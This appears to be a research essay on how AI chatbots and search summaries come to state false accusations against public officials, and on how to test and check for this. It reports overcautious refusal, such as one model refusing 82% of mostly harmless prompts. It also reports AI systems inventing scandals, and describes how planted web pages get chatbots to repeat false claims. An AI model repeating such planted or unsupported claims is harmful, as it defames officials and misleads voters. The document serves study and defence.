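Grok at least kept the word "rumors". A model that summarises or rewrites a page can lose such words altogether.

> Page: "A former clerk alleged, without offering proof, that Mayor Garrow took bribes."
>
> False answer: "A former clerk revealed that Mayor Garrow took bribes."

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite it. They asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, whose judgements they had compared with those of 129 people, then rated whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of rewrites changed the level of certainty, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

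The models changed the certainty of scientific findings most often when the researchers asked for a rewrite in the style of a *New York Times* report. Two of the smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so in about 75% of these rewrites, often by using stronger verbs such as "discovered". News stories written by people about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, though that was not a controlled comparison. Among the larger models, Claude Opus 4.7 still changed it in 56% of news rewrites and GPT-5.4 in 46%, slightly more than the smallest model in its family. Instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty, and to add nothing unsupported, cut the average for news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised and lowered the certainty about equally often, which helps on average but does little for an official when a summary makes a claim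 about them sound more certain.

None of these sentences accused anyone, but the results for medicine suggest that models might change accusations less often than scientific findings. Models changed between 12.5% and 38% of the radiology sentences. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may have encountered a scientific claim before and revert to the familiar wording, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient. An allegation about a small-town mayor is likely to be similarly unfamiliar. But errors in the medical sentences accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An accusation can also pass through several versions, for example when a chatbot summarises an AI-written article based on a social media post.

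A summary can lose "alleged" and keep "bribes". Kwon (2026) argues in *Explicit, Not Longer* that developers design compression to discard words that do not carry the answer, such as hedges, attributions and dates. Kwon tested this on the notes that AI assistants store for later use, asking models to compress eight notes into 25 words. When a note marked a claim as doubtful with a bracketed tag such as "(unconfirmed)", Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the claim as plain fact 28% of the time, kept the doubt 21% of the time, and dropped the claim in the remaining cases. Putting the doubt in a separate labelled field cut the plain-fact rate to 11% and raised the share that kept the doubt to 44%. The word limits were deliberately severe, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The labelled format also had trouble when sources disagreed, because one field then had to hold two attributions.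 Most accusations against officials involve such a disagreement, between an accuser and a denial.

Rumours may lose their warnings more easily than formal reports do. In earlier work that Kwon describes, 55% of stored notes based on conversational hearsay lost the claim's original status, against 7% of those based on business email. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges more than formal ones. If the same holds for accusations, "no idea if it's true" in a forum post is more likely to be dropped than "the defendant allegedly" in a court report, even though the forum post needs its warning more.

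### Merging two people

A summary can keep every fact about a crime and attach it to the wrong person.

> Page: "Mayor Garrow's office announced that police had charged Colm Hadley, 56, with fraud."
>
> False answer: "Police have charged Mayor Garrow with fraud."

In October 2024 the local news site Hoodline made nearly the same mistake when it falsely reported that the district attorney (the chief prosecutor) of San Mateo County, California, had been charged with murder. The district attorney's office had charged another man and posted on X that he would have to answer the charges in court. The post began with the defendant's name, directly below the account name, "San Mateo County District Attorney".

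Techdirt's *AI Sludge Local News Site Hoodline Falsely Accuses San Mateo DA* credits a Bluesky user with working out how the error happened. A line break separated the account name, "San Mateo County District Attorney", from the start of the post. Without that break, the account name reads as the defendant's job title. The original first sentence of Hoodline's article put the defendant's name directly after those words and said that he was being held to answer for murder.

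In an editor's note, Hoodline (2024) instead blamed a typo that had left out two words. The corrected sentence does add two words, "charged" and "who", so that it now says the district attorney charged the man, who is being held to answer. But the headline also named the district attorney as the person charged, according to Futurism's *AI-Powered News Site Accidentally Accuses District Attorney of Murder* (2024), and leaving two words out of a sentence would not put the same false claim in the headline. The run-together name remains an inference without Hoodline's logs, but it explains the exact wording.

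The mistake was easy to catch, because the rest of the article described the district attorney's office investigating the suspect, and a quick search would have shown that the district attorney had a different name from the suspect's. Hoodline promised in a disclaimer that humans were involved in its journalism, but the byline belonged to an AI-generated persona. Techdirt's writer overlooked the small "AI" label beside it. He had found the story through Google News, a second automated system that had already passed on the false accusation.

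Retrieval makes this kind of error more likely when names are similar, as when Bing confused an aerospace educator with a convicted man. A model can also reverse roles, as ChatGPT did with Brian Hood. *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (Thorne, 2024) describes a journalist whom an AI system wrongly presented as the culprit in cases he had covered. AI systems can also confuse companies with one another, and a court in Munich has ruled on such a case.

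### Missing an acquittal or a correction

Sometimes an answer accurately repeats an outdated page. Suppose prosecutors had charged Garrow with bribery in 2021 and a jury had acquitted her in 2023.

Suppose a model draws on two pages, titled "Mayor Garrow denies bribery charge" (2021) and "Jury clears Garrow of bribery" (2023). If it answers, "Mayor Garrow is facing a bribery charge," the answer is false because the jury cleared Garrow of bribery.

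The search may have returned only the older story, or the model may have received both stories and failed to put them in order. Compression tends to drop details such as dates, and a report of a charge reads like current news without its date. Little direct evidence shows how often models make this mistake. Ahdritz and Kleiman left outdated information to future work and expected it to be harder for models to discard than information from plainly untrustworthy sources.

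In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting details about fictional people, places and things, attributed to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals and social media accounts. Most models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals and social media. This is encouraging, because a court record of an acquittal should then count for more than a social media post.

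But the preference reversed when the same social media claim appeared twice. All 13 models then favoured it over the government source, even when both copies came from the same account. When the researchers credited a single copy of the claim to two accounts, the models mostly still favoured the government source. The reversal therefore came from repeating the text, not from the number of people vouching for it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Extra training on one small model worked much better.

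An arrest often produces several nearly identical stories, because news sites copy the same police statement, while an acquittal years later may produce only one. If models favour the repeated claim here, as they did in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, they will tend to report the older charge over the acquittal. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used tables of neutral facts and forced the models to choose. A model writing freely could mention both the charge and the acquittal.

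Corrections have a similar weakness. Hoodline added its note to its own page, but the note doesn't correct copies made earlier. In another case, the Mid Hudson News reported a fatal shooting in Newburgh, New York, that never happened. Kennedy's *A murder that didn't happen* recounts how the aggregation site NewsBreak picked up the false story and then published an AI-written commentary that wrongly blamed it on the rise of social media. A search can still find a page like that if it stays online after the original publisher has withdrawn its report.

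### When almost nothing reliable exists

All these failures are more dangerous when few good pages exist to contradict a bad one. A search for a national politician returns thousands of pages, while a search for Garrow might return the town's website, a few old articles and whatever else people have written about her. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable coverage a data void.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions based on false pro-Kremlin claims, repeating each question several times in Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. Almost all of those citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered.

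The company NewsGuard had earlier reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and blamed a deliberate campaign to feed falsehoods to AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions and counted answers even when they flagged the claims as disinformation. They think gaps in coverage explain more than manipulation does. The two can also work together. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how propagandists can spread a story across fringe sites until it fills a gap in coverage and AI systems repeat it.

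Alyukov and colleagues consider the risk to ordinary users low because a false answer requires a very specific question, a poorly covered topic and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards. That is reasonable for world politics, but the first two conditions are normal for a small-town mayor, since nearly any question about her conduct is specific and concerns a topic with little coverage. Their study was small and did not include local officials, so it does not show how often the safeguards would fail in such cases.

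False claims can fill the gap even when no one intends to deceive an AI system. If a neighbour pastes the false forum post about Garrow into a Facebook group and two aggregation sites copy it, a search may return four pages that all rest on one anonymous claim. A reader who opened them would notice the identical wording, but Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that this repetition may make a model more likely to accept the claim. Automated news sites are another source of false reports. According to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News, Hoodline began with a mission to cover "news deserts", places that other outlets neglect, and later began filling its site with AI-generated articles. In a news desert, a false story from such a site might be the only report a search can find.

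When reliable sources are missing, a model can also draw on satire. Soon after launch, Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the advice to joking Reddit posts and articles from the satirical site *The Onion*. If a parody newsletter falsely announced that Garrow had sold the town hall to pay for a boat, Pellbrook's residents would recognise the joke. But a model might receive only one paragraph, without the title or surrounding jokes that show it is a parody.

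Someone can also plant a false page on purpose with very little effort. Early in 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not present it as true. Other chatbots sometimes flagged the article as a possible joke, so Germain added the words "this is not satire", and for a while they seemed to treat it as more credible, according to his account in the Namibian Sun (2026).

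He then invented several traffic officers who were famous for hula-hooping and assigned them to police departments. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for them, Google's AI Overview described two by name. Both tests used harmless claims, and chatbots may be less likely to repeat a page that alleges a crime. But a person with a grudge against Garrow could publish a false accusation just as easily, and few other pages would contradict it.

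Better citation will not remove this problem. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) argues that models fabricate fewer references as they improve, but that even a system that cites perfectly depends on the quality of the pages it finds. A service can use only sources it has vetted. It would then be unable to answer many questions, but giving no answer about Garrow would be better than repeating a false rumour.

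Publishing a denial may not be enough to fill the gap, and could make matters worse. A reporter at Business Insider tried to displace Germain with a rival hot-dog article and failed. Germain guessed that his own claim appeared on more pages, including the BBC article in which he explained that it was untrue. If he is right, an official who repeats an accusation in full to deny it may give the search engine another page that matches the rumour.

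## Estimating how often it happens and how much harm it does

The false accusations against Marsha Blackburn and Brian Hood became public because somebody noticed them and complained. Nobody counted the harmless answers about other officials, so we can't tell from these cases how often AI systems make false accusations. Measuring the rate requires a planned test. Estimating the harm also requires knowing how many people read a false answer, whether they believe it and what they do next.

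### A test procedure

A tester should begin by choosing similar numbers of national, regional and small-town officials, from places with different languages. A list of famous senators would make almost any model look safe, because models are usually accurate about them. Most of the officials should have no misconduct on record. Some should have misconduct that a court has proved, because otherwise a model that said every official had a clean record would get a perfect score.

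The tester should ask a neutral question and a leading one about each official. For Garrow, the neutral question could be "Has Mayor Ilse Garrow been accused of taking bribes?" and the leading one "Why did Mayor Garrow take bribes?", which falsely assumes she did. The tester should report a rate for each kind of question, because an average would depend on how many leading questions the tester wrote.

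The tester then asks each question several times in new conversations, since the same question can produce different answers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software for this kind of test. The software treats each answer as one sample of the possible answers, and it can run the trials in random order so that a model update partway through is less likely to distort a comparison.

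Tests in new conversations miss some of what real users see, because many chatbots store notes about their users. Hagar tested how such notes affect the sources that six models cite when answering questions about the 2026 U.S. midterm elections, keeping the search results fixed across 3,000 trials. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citation of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 percentage points. A user with such a note may be more likely than a new user to get an answer about Garrow that rests on a rumour, so some trials should include such a note. The tester should also use the same product as the public. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the same model can handle political questions differently depending on the language and on whether it is run as a downloaded copy or through the company's service.

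To grade an answer, the tester splits it into claims and checks each accusation against court records, ethics rulings and archived news. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) applies this method to officials' careers and includes a check for facts that are about someone else. Because falsity can be hard to prove, the tester should count an accusation as an error if no record available at the time supported it, even if evidence emerges later, as it did after Grok's guess about Giovanni Capriglione.

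A test of this size produces thousands of answers, so evaluators may want another model to grade them. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), an AI grader agreed with people on 76% to 86% of the claims in AI-written biographies, depending on the language, while two people agreed with each other on 88% to 100%. Even a small grading error rate matters a lot when false accusations are rare. Suppose 30 of 3,000 answers contain a false accusation, and an AI grader catches all 30 but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag about 89 answers, about two-thirds of which contain no false accusation. People should therefore check every flagged answer and a random sample of the others.

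A grader's instructions can also lead it to approve false accusations. *PolitNuggets* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find obscure facts about politicians, tells its grader to choose "likely_true" if the evidence is thin or ambiguous. That rule may be reasonable for a past job title, but a grader that applied it to accusations could approve the false claim about Garrow based on one forum post.

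A study should report false accusations and wrongful denials of proven misconduct separately, along with how often the model declined to answer. The table compares three invented chatbots, each asked once about each of 300 officials. Courts have found that 60 of the officials committed misconduct, and the other 240 have none on record.

| Chatbot | False accusations (of 240) | Wrongful denials (of 60) | Declined (of 300) |
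|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Usually answers | 6 | 3 | 30 |

If a company published only its false accusations, a chatbot that concealed every proven crime would look perfect. A single error rate would also be misleading, because it would combine false accusations, which harm officials, with wrongful denials, which harm voters who wanted to know about a real conviction.

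### What a clean result allows

A model that makes no false accusations in 300 independent trials could still have a true rate of about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false accusations in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians usually treat 5% as the cut-off, which gives the rule of three: after *n* trials with no false accusations, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*.

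If a model makes no false accusations in 300 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If people ask it 10,000 similar questions a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 false accusations a day. The real number could be anywhere from zero to 100, and 300 trials are too few to narrow that range. Lowering the upper limit to one a day would take about 30,000 trials with no false accusations. A single false accusation in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

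The limit also applies only to questions like those in the test. A system that makes no false accusations in 300 answers to neutral questions about senators may still make them often when asked leading questions or questions about small-town mayors.

### Why many answers about one mayor count as few trials

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Thirty answers about Garrow are not, because they all draw on the same training text or the same few web pages. A model that has wrongly linked her name with bribery may accuse her falsely in most of the 30 answers, while a model that has not will probably accuse her in none. Even 30 answers without a false accusation would not show whether the model falsely accuses other mayors.

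Suppose a model reliably makes false accusations about one official in 50 and never about the others. A tester who asks about ten randomly chosen officials, 30 times each, has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing every affected official and getting 300 clean answers. At the 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a model that reliably makes false accusations about up to 26% of all officials.

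When answers about the same person are only partly alike, a standard correction gives the number of independent trials they are worth:

effective trials = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per official − 1) × correlation)

The correlation runs from 0, when answers about one official are no more alike than answers about different officials, to 1, when they are always the same. At a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 19 independent trials, and finding no false accusations is still consistent with a rate as high as roughly 15%. A tester who finds no false accusations can't estimate the correlation from the results, so it is safer to treat the number of officials, not answers, as the sample size. A tester collecting 3,000 answers will learn more by asking about 300 officials ten times each than about 30 officials 100 times each.

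A large number of chatbot answers can make a study's evidence look stronger than it is. AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (2024) analysed 107,021 answers about voting, parties and candidates. They came from 512 prompts, an average of 209 answers per prompt, so they contain much less independent information about candidates than the same number of answers to different prompts would.

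### What existing tests have measured

No published audit appears to have measured how often current AI systems falsely accuse public officials. The closest study is *Generative AI and elections* (2023), by AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, which asked an older chatbot, Microsoft's Bing Chat, about elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Bing Chat combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with web search. Microsoft's blocks on automated access limited the study to 867 of its 3,515 prompts. Thirteen people graded 1,374 of the answers. About 31% contained a factual error, 39% evaded the question and 30% were fully accurate.

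A test should report evasions because they can make a chatbot's error rate look lower. Leaving evasions out, Bing Chat was wrong slightly more than half the time in both French and German, compared with 28% in English. When evasions are counted as responses, its error rate was 24% in French and 37% in German. The French rate was lower because Bing Chat evaded 58% of the French questions.

Most of the errors the study describes concerned polls, dates and lists of candidates, and its grading scheme had no separate category for accusations. But the study included the prompt "Explain to me why there are allegations of corruption against", followed by a politician's name. Bing Chat responded more often than not with an invented controversy, and it never produced the same false story twice when the researchers repeated a prompt. Swissinfo's *How artificial intelligence is fabricating scandals on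 Swiss politicians* reports that it also falsely tied some candidates to real cases. After Microsoft said it had corrected some answers, the researchers ran three more prompts of this kind and got invented stories from two.

This is good evidence that a leading question could make a 2023 chatbot invent scandals about real candidates. The researchers did not test neutral questions alongside the leading one, so their results don't give a rate for neutral questions. Later models may also behave quite differently.

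Newer results on leading questions are more encouraging, though they concern election procedures, not people. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with questions built on false or misleading claims about matters such as voting machines and ballot drop boxes. No model affirmed the claims in more than two of its 50 English answers (4%). Because each model answered so few questions, and each only once, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. The researchers reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public versions have.

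Other audits from 2026 covered elections more generally. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). De la Fuente and colleagues classed only 12% of English answers to ordinary voter questions as outdated or inaccurate. Much of the gap is probably due to different questions and grading standards, which is a reason not to use either figure as an estimate of false accusations.

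*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's defamation tests on two open-weight Swiss models before their release. Testers working in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian asked for information about private people and tried to get the models to accept that a nonexistent lawsuit was real. The models almost always rejected the false lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the researchers chose as a language with relatively little training text. The models also usually refused to write about the private people at all.

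The report gives no counts, so nobody can calculate a rate or apply the rule of three. The refusals may also partly reflect a general reluctance to answer. On a separate set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the smaller Apertus model refused 82%, up from 4% at an earlier stage of its training. A model is usually right to refuse to discuss a private person, but voters have good reason to ask about a mayor's record, so a test of officials could give a worse result because the models would have to answer more often. The weakness in Serbian is still a warning for officials whose constituents speak a less common language.

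A different kind of test measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* covers subjects including law, health and business, and has 3,000 questions, each asked once, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% therefore gives 10 wrong answers, not 50.

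In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%, so small models such as Gemma do not have to guess.

These rates measure guessing, which can lead to false accusations, but the questions are not about officials' misconduct. Models may guess less when the subject is a crime, or more when it is an obscure politician. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) checked facts drawn from one model in seven subject areas and found the highest error rate, 27.3%, in politics, although facts about people were among the most reliable.

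### How many people see a false answer

The harm from a false accusation depends on how many people see it, how many believe it, and what happens when they do. Even a low error rate can expose many people to false accusations if enough of them ask. A February 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that 39% of U.S. voters were very or somewhat likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections.

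Few actual chatbot conversations seem to be about elections. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 1,501 of 202,521 chatbot conversations, or 0.74%, concerned the midterms. The researchers identified them by keywords, which would miss a question about a mayor's honesty that never mentioned an election. Even at that rate, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would have 7,400 about the midterms, and the largest chatbots handle far more.

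Search summaries probably reach more people than chatbots do, because users see them without choosing to consult an AI system. De la Fuente and colleagues cite figures showing that about 60% of Americans say they read such summaries, compared with roughly 10% who get news from chatbots. The wording of a search also affects whether a summary appears. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed 68,879 Google searches made by 900 U.S. adults in March 2025. Only 8% of searches of one or two words produced an AI summary, compared with 60% of those that began with a question word such as "who" or "why". A voter who asked why people were talking about Ilse Garrow would therefore have been more likely to see a summary than one who typed only her name.

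### Whether readers check it and believe it

Very few readers open the sources cited in an AI summary. In Pew's data, users clicked a link inside the summary on just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. At that 1% rate, if 1,000 people saw a summary that falsely accused Garrow and linked to the forum post, about ten would open a cited page and could discover that the source was anonymous.

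PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reported Google's objection that the study used "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches. The objection has some merit for the comparison between 8% and 15%. Summaries appear more often for questions, which people may be able to settle without visiting a website, so the difference does not prove that summaries reduce clicks. Pew also reran the March searches in April to see which produced summaries, and some results may have changed in between. But the 1% figure would probably still be small without these problems. Links help readers only if readers open them and the linked pages support the answer, which studies of citation accuracy examine.

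A reader who doesn't click through from a summary may believe it, but may also distrust it and leave, or remember it as a rumour. Henderson and colleagues give three reasons to expect people to believe a chatbot's false claims: in people's experience, stories that look authoritative are generally true, chatbots are accurate on many subjects, and most users do not know that chatbots invent things. These reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements of how often people believe such claims.

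Experiments on political persuasion give mixed evidence. *Polistemics* (2026) cites studies in which models shifted users' opinions even when only supplying information, but the eight-week field experiment found little effect on political views. Neither result shows whether readers would believe a false accusation against a particular official. People often hold firm views on taxes or immigration, but many voters have no opinion about whether their mayor is honest, so a single false answer could influence them more. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing volunteers an AI answer that falsely accuses an invented candidate, asking whether they believe it and would vote for the candidate, and then explaining the deception. Using an invented candidate would avoid spreading a false accusation about a real one.

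### What happens to the official

The harm depends heavily on whether the false accusations are spread across many officials or concentrated on one. Suppose 500 people ask a chatbot about each of 50 mayors, and 2% of all the answers, or 500, contain a false accusation. If these are spread evenly, ten people receive a false answer about Garrow, one of the mayors. If they are all about her, 500 people do. Suppose half of the people who receive a false answer about her believe it and decide not to vote for her. She loses five votes in the first case and 250 in the second, enough to lose an election she would otherwise have won by 200. The average error rate is 2% in both cases, so testers should also publish the highest rate for any single official.

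Estimates need to separate documented harm to real officials from harm that someone fears or alleges. ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood was guilty of bribery reached members of the public and forced him to respond, but this does not show that it lost him votes or work. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics warn that invented scandals could lose candidates votes, but they did not measure any effect on voters.

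Lawsuits allege more serious losses. Robby Starbuck, who is not an official, sued Meta in 2025 over false statements by its Llama model that linked him to a crime. According to the summary in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), his complaint alleges that the statements damaged his reputation and personal life and that Meta refused to correct the record. In separate cases, Starbuck claims that Google's false statements about him reached a large audience, and Wolf River, the Minnesota solar company, claims that it lost business because of a false summary by Google. These are allegations, so an estimate should not count them as measured losses.

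Better evidence would connect a particular answer to a particular consequence. For example, a threatening message might quote the chatbot's wording, or an employer might cite the false answer when withdrawing a job offer. A lost election is harder to attribute to a false answer, because voters have many reasons for their choices and the same rumour may be circulating without AI. An official who discovers a false answer should therefore save it with the date and the exact question, and keep any message from someone who mentions having read it. These records would also help show whether the harm continued after a correction, since people may still believe the false answer.

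## Checking the sources before an accusation is stated

An AI company can prevent many false accusations by checking a drafted answer against its sources before anyone reads it. Newspapers make similar checks before they link a named person to corruption, although a chatbot has seconds to do this rather than hours.

The example in this section is Lena Marsh, the invented deputy mayor of the invented harbour town of Port Alder. A user asks a chatbot whether Marsh is corrupt, and the chatbot's search returns six pages:

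- an anonymous forum post from March, claiming without evidence that the deputy mayor takes money from a dredging company
- three blogs that repeat the unproven claim in nearly the same words
- an April newspaper report that the town's auditor has opened an audit of harbour contracts
- the auditor's report from September, which finds no wrongdoing

The model then drafts an answer that presents the unproven claim as fact: "Lena Marsh, the deputy mayor of Port Alder, takes money from a dredging company, according to several sources, and auditors are investigating her."

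### The procedure, applied to Lena Marsh

Whoever checks the draft should take seven steps, in this order:

1. Split the draft into single claims.
2. Confirm that each source is about the right person.
3. Find the passage that supports each claim.
4. Grade the source of that passage.
5. Trace copies to their origin.
6. Look for the latest outcome.
7. State, qualify or drop each claim.

The draft about Marsh claims that she is deputy mayor, that she takes money (which is unproven), that several sources say so, and that auditors are investigating her. Checking these four claims separately helps because a checker that judges a whole answer at once tends to approve it when most of it is right. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checking tool that got 15 news summaries right where a single model got them wrong, in eight cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time.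 Software splits text well, but a person is better at noticing what two sentences imply together. "Marsh oversees the harbour contracts. Auditors are looking for bribes" suggests guilt even if each sentence is accurate.

The forum post gives a title but no name, so the checker has to confirm that Marsh was deputy mayor in March. If she took office in June, the post is about her predecessor. Software can compare names, offices, places and dates, and should reject a source when these details do not match. If two people share a name and a town, a human should decide which one the source is about.

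Software should do most of the work of finding the passage that supports a claim, and it should search every page the system fetched, because the link beside the claim may point to the wrong page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of chatbots' claims were supported by a different cited page, and that others rested on search results the chatbot never cited or possibly on the model's memory. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), Goo, Kim and colleagues tested simple word matching on research papers and found that it ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But word matching cannot tell support from contradiction, because "the auditor found that Marsh took money" and "the auditor found no sign that Marsh took money" use almost the same words.

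A source deserves weight on a claim if its author was in a position to know, shows evidence and can be held to account for mistakes. The forum post is speculative. The newspaper is a good source for the fact that an audit was opened, which a reporter can confirm with the auditor, but it has no evidence about whether Marsh took money. The auditor's report is strong evidence only about the contracts the auditors examined. Developers should make grading sources a separate step, because models in the SMeL Test could recognise a poor source when asked but still used it when writing. Software can tell a court's website from a forum, but a person should check an unfamiliar local site, which might belong to a good reporter or to somebody with a grudge.

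Next, the checker looks for sources that copied one another. The blogs appeared within two days of the forum post and share its phrasing. Software is good at spotting shared phrasing but less good at recognising a paraphrase, and it can't detect that two reporters telephoned the same person. The newspaper is a less obvious case. Suppose it reports that the auditor acted after a resident sent in the forum post. The audit was then opened because of the same anonymous claim, and treating its opening as separate evidence against Marsh would be circular.

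The September report also makes the April story out of date. Software can search for later rulings and sort them by date. But a small town may publish an outcome only in scanned minutes, or not at all, so someone may have to phone the town clerk. If the search finds no outcome, the checker does not know whether the case is still open.

The table shows what happens to each claim.

| Claim in the draft | What the sources support | Decision |
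|---|---|---|
| Marsh is deputy mayor of Port Alder | The town's website and the audit report confirm it | State |
| She takes money from a dredging company (unproven) | One anonymous post without evidence | Drop |
| Several sources say so | One post and three copies of it | Drop |
| Auditors are investigating her | An audit of harbour contracts opened in April and found no wrongdoing | Qualify: give the audit's scope and result |

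A newsroom or a team evaluating a chatbot can do all seven steps by hand, but a chatbot that answers millions of questions can't wait for a person to check each answer. The safest default for its developer is to have it leave an accusation out until a person has reviewed the sources, then store the result and a date for checking it again. Reviewing each official once would be much less work than reviewing every answer, and most officials would never need a review.

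### Why four copies count as one source

The draft about Marsh said "several sources", which a reader would reasonably find more convincing than "an anonymous post". A short calculation shows how much this wording can mislead. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false.

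odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before a checker reads any evidence, that an official in Marsh's position takes bribes, and that an anonymous post like this one is four times as likely to appear if she does as if she doesn't. Both numbers are illustrative, and a real checker would rarely have good estimates of either.

A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%. The post is a reason to look further, but the accusation is still much more likely to be false than true.

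Suppose a checker wrongly treats the post and the three blogs as four independent sources. It multiplies the odds by 4 four times and gets 256 to 19, or about a 93% probability that Marsh is guilty, even though it has no new evidence about her.

Multiplying the sources' likelihood ratios is correct only if each source could be right or wrong independently of the others. A blogger who copies every scandalous post would have copied this one whether it was true or false, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 17%. If the blogger investigates first and discards half of the false stories but none of the true ones, the copy has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability to about 30%.

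The mistake can also persist despite good evidence in the official's favour. Suppose an audit would find nothing in 90% of cases where the official was innocent and in 30% of cases where she was guilty. A clean audit has a likelihood ratio of one third, which lowers the correct 17% to about 7%, close to where it started, but lowers the mistaken 93% only to about 82%. A checker that counted the copies would therefore still rate Marsh as probably guilty after the auditor had found no wrongdoing.

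Language models seem prone to this error, since those tested by Schuster and colleagues preferred a social media claim to a government source once the claim appeared twice. Developers can correct for this by grouping pages with a common origin before weighing them. Hobbs and Hinson's tool counts evidence from a shared origin only once. However, their published test gave the tool only one text for each claim, so the results do not show how well it recognises copies.

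### How software checks whether a passage supports a claim

Models add unsupported claims even when they are given the source. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 test in which models summarised a supplied document. The latest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

An automated support checker tests whether a passage entails a claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. For example, "The town auditor has opened an audit of the harbour contracts" entails that an audit has begun, but not that auditors are investigating Marsh personally, much less the unproven claim that she took money. The checker is usually a language model. Many checkers give a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the passage is to support the claim, and the developer picks a cut-off below which the system flags the claim. A higher cut-off flags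 more unsupported claims but also more supported ones.

The best checkers score about 80% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Hobbs and Hinson tested their tool on 29,320 human-labelled claims from 11 datasets. It scored 79.5%, level with the best published system. It accepted 81.9% of the supported claims and rejected 77.2% of the unsupported ones, so about 23 of every 100 unsupported claims got through. One of the models it uses was more lenient on its own, accepting 89.1% of the supported claims and rejecting 66.6% of the unsupported ones.

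Results were worse on full-length news articles, which are closer to what a checker would read about an official. The tool caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, and the lenient model caught 21. Many of the errors that only the tool caught gave a wrong time or quantity or swapped two sides. ChatGPT made that kind of swap when it falsely described Brian Hood, a whistleblower, as a criminal. Hobbs and Hinson sell the tool, but they have released its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score.

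Checkers have the most trouble when a source does not address the claim. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models judged deliberately tricky claims about court decisions. They wrongly called 15.4% of the claims supported when the decision did not mention the point, compared with 4.3% when the decision contradicted it. Accusations against officials will often be of the first kind. For example, the newspaper report about Port Alder discusses Marsh's town, her contracts and an audit, but not whether she is honest.

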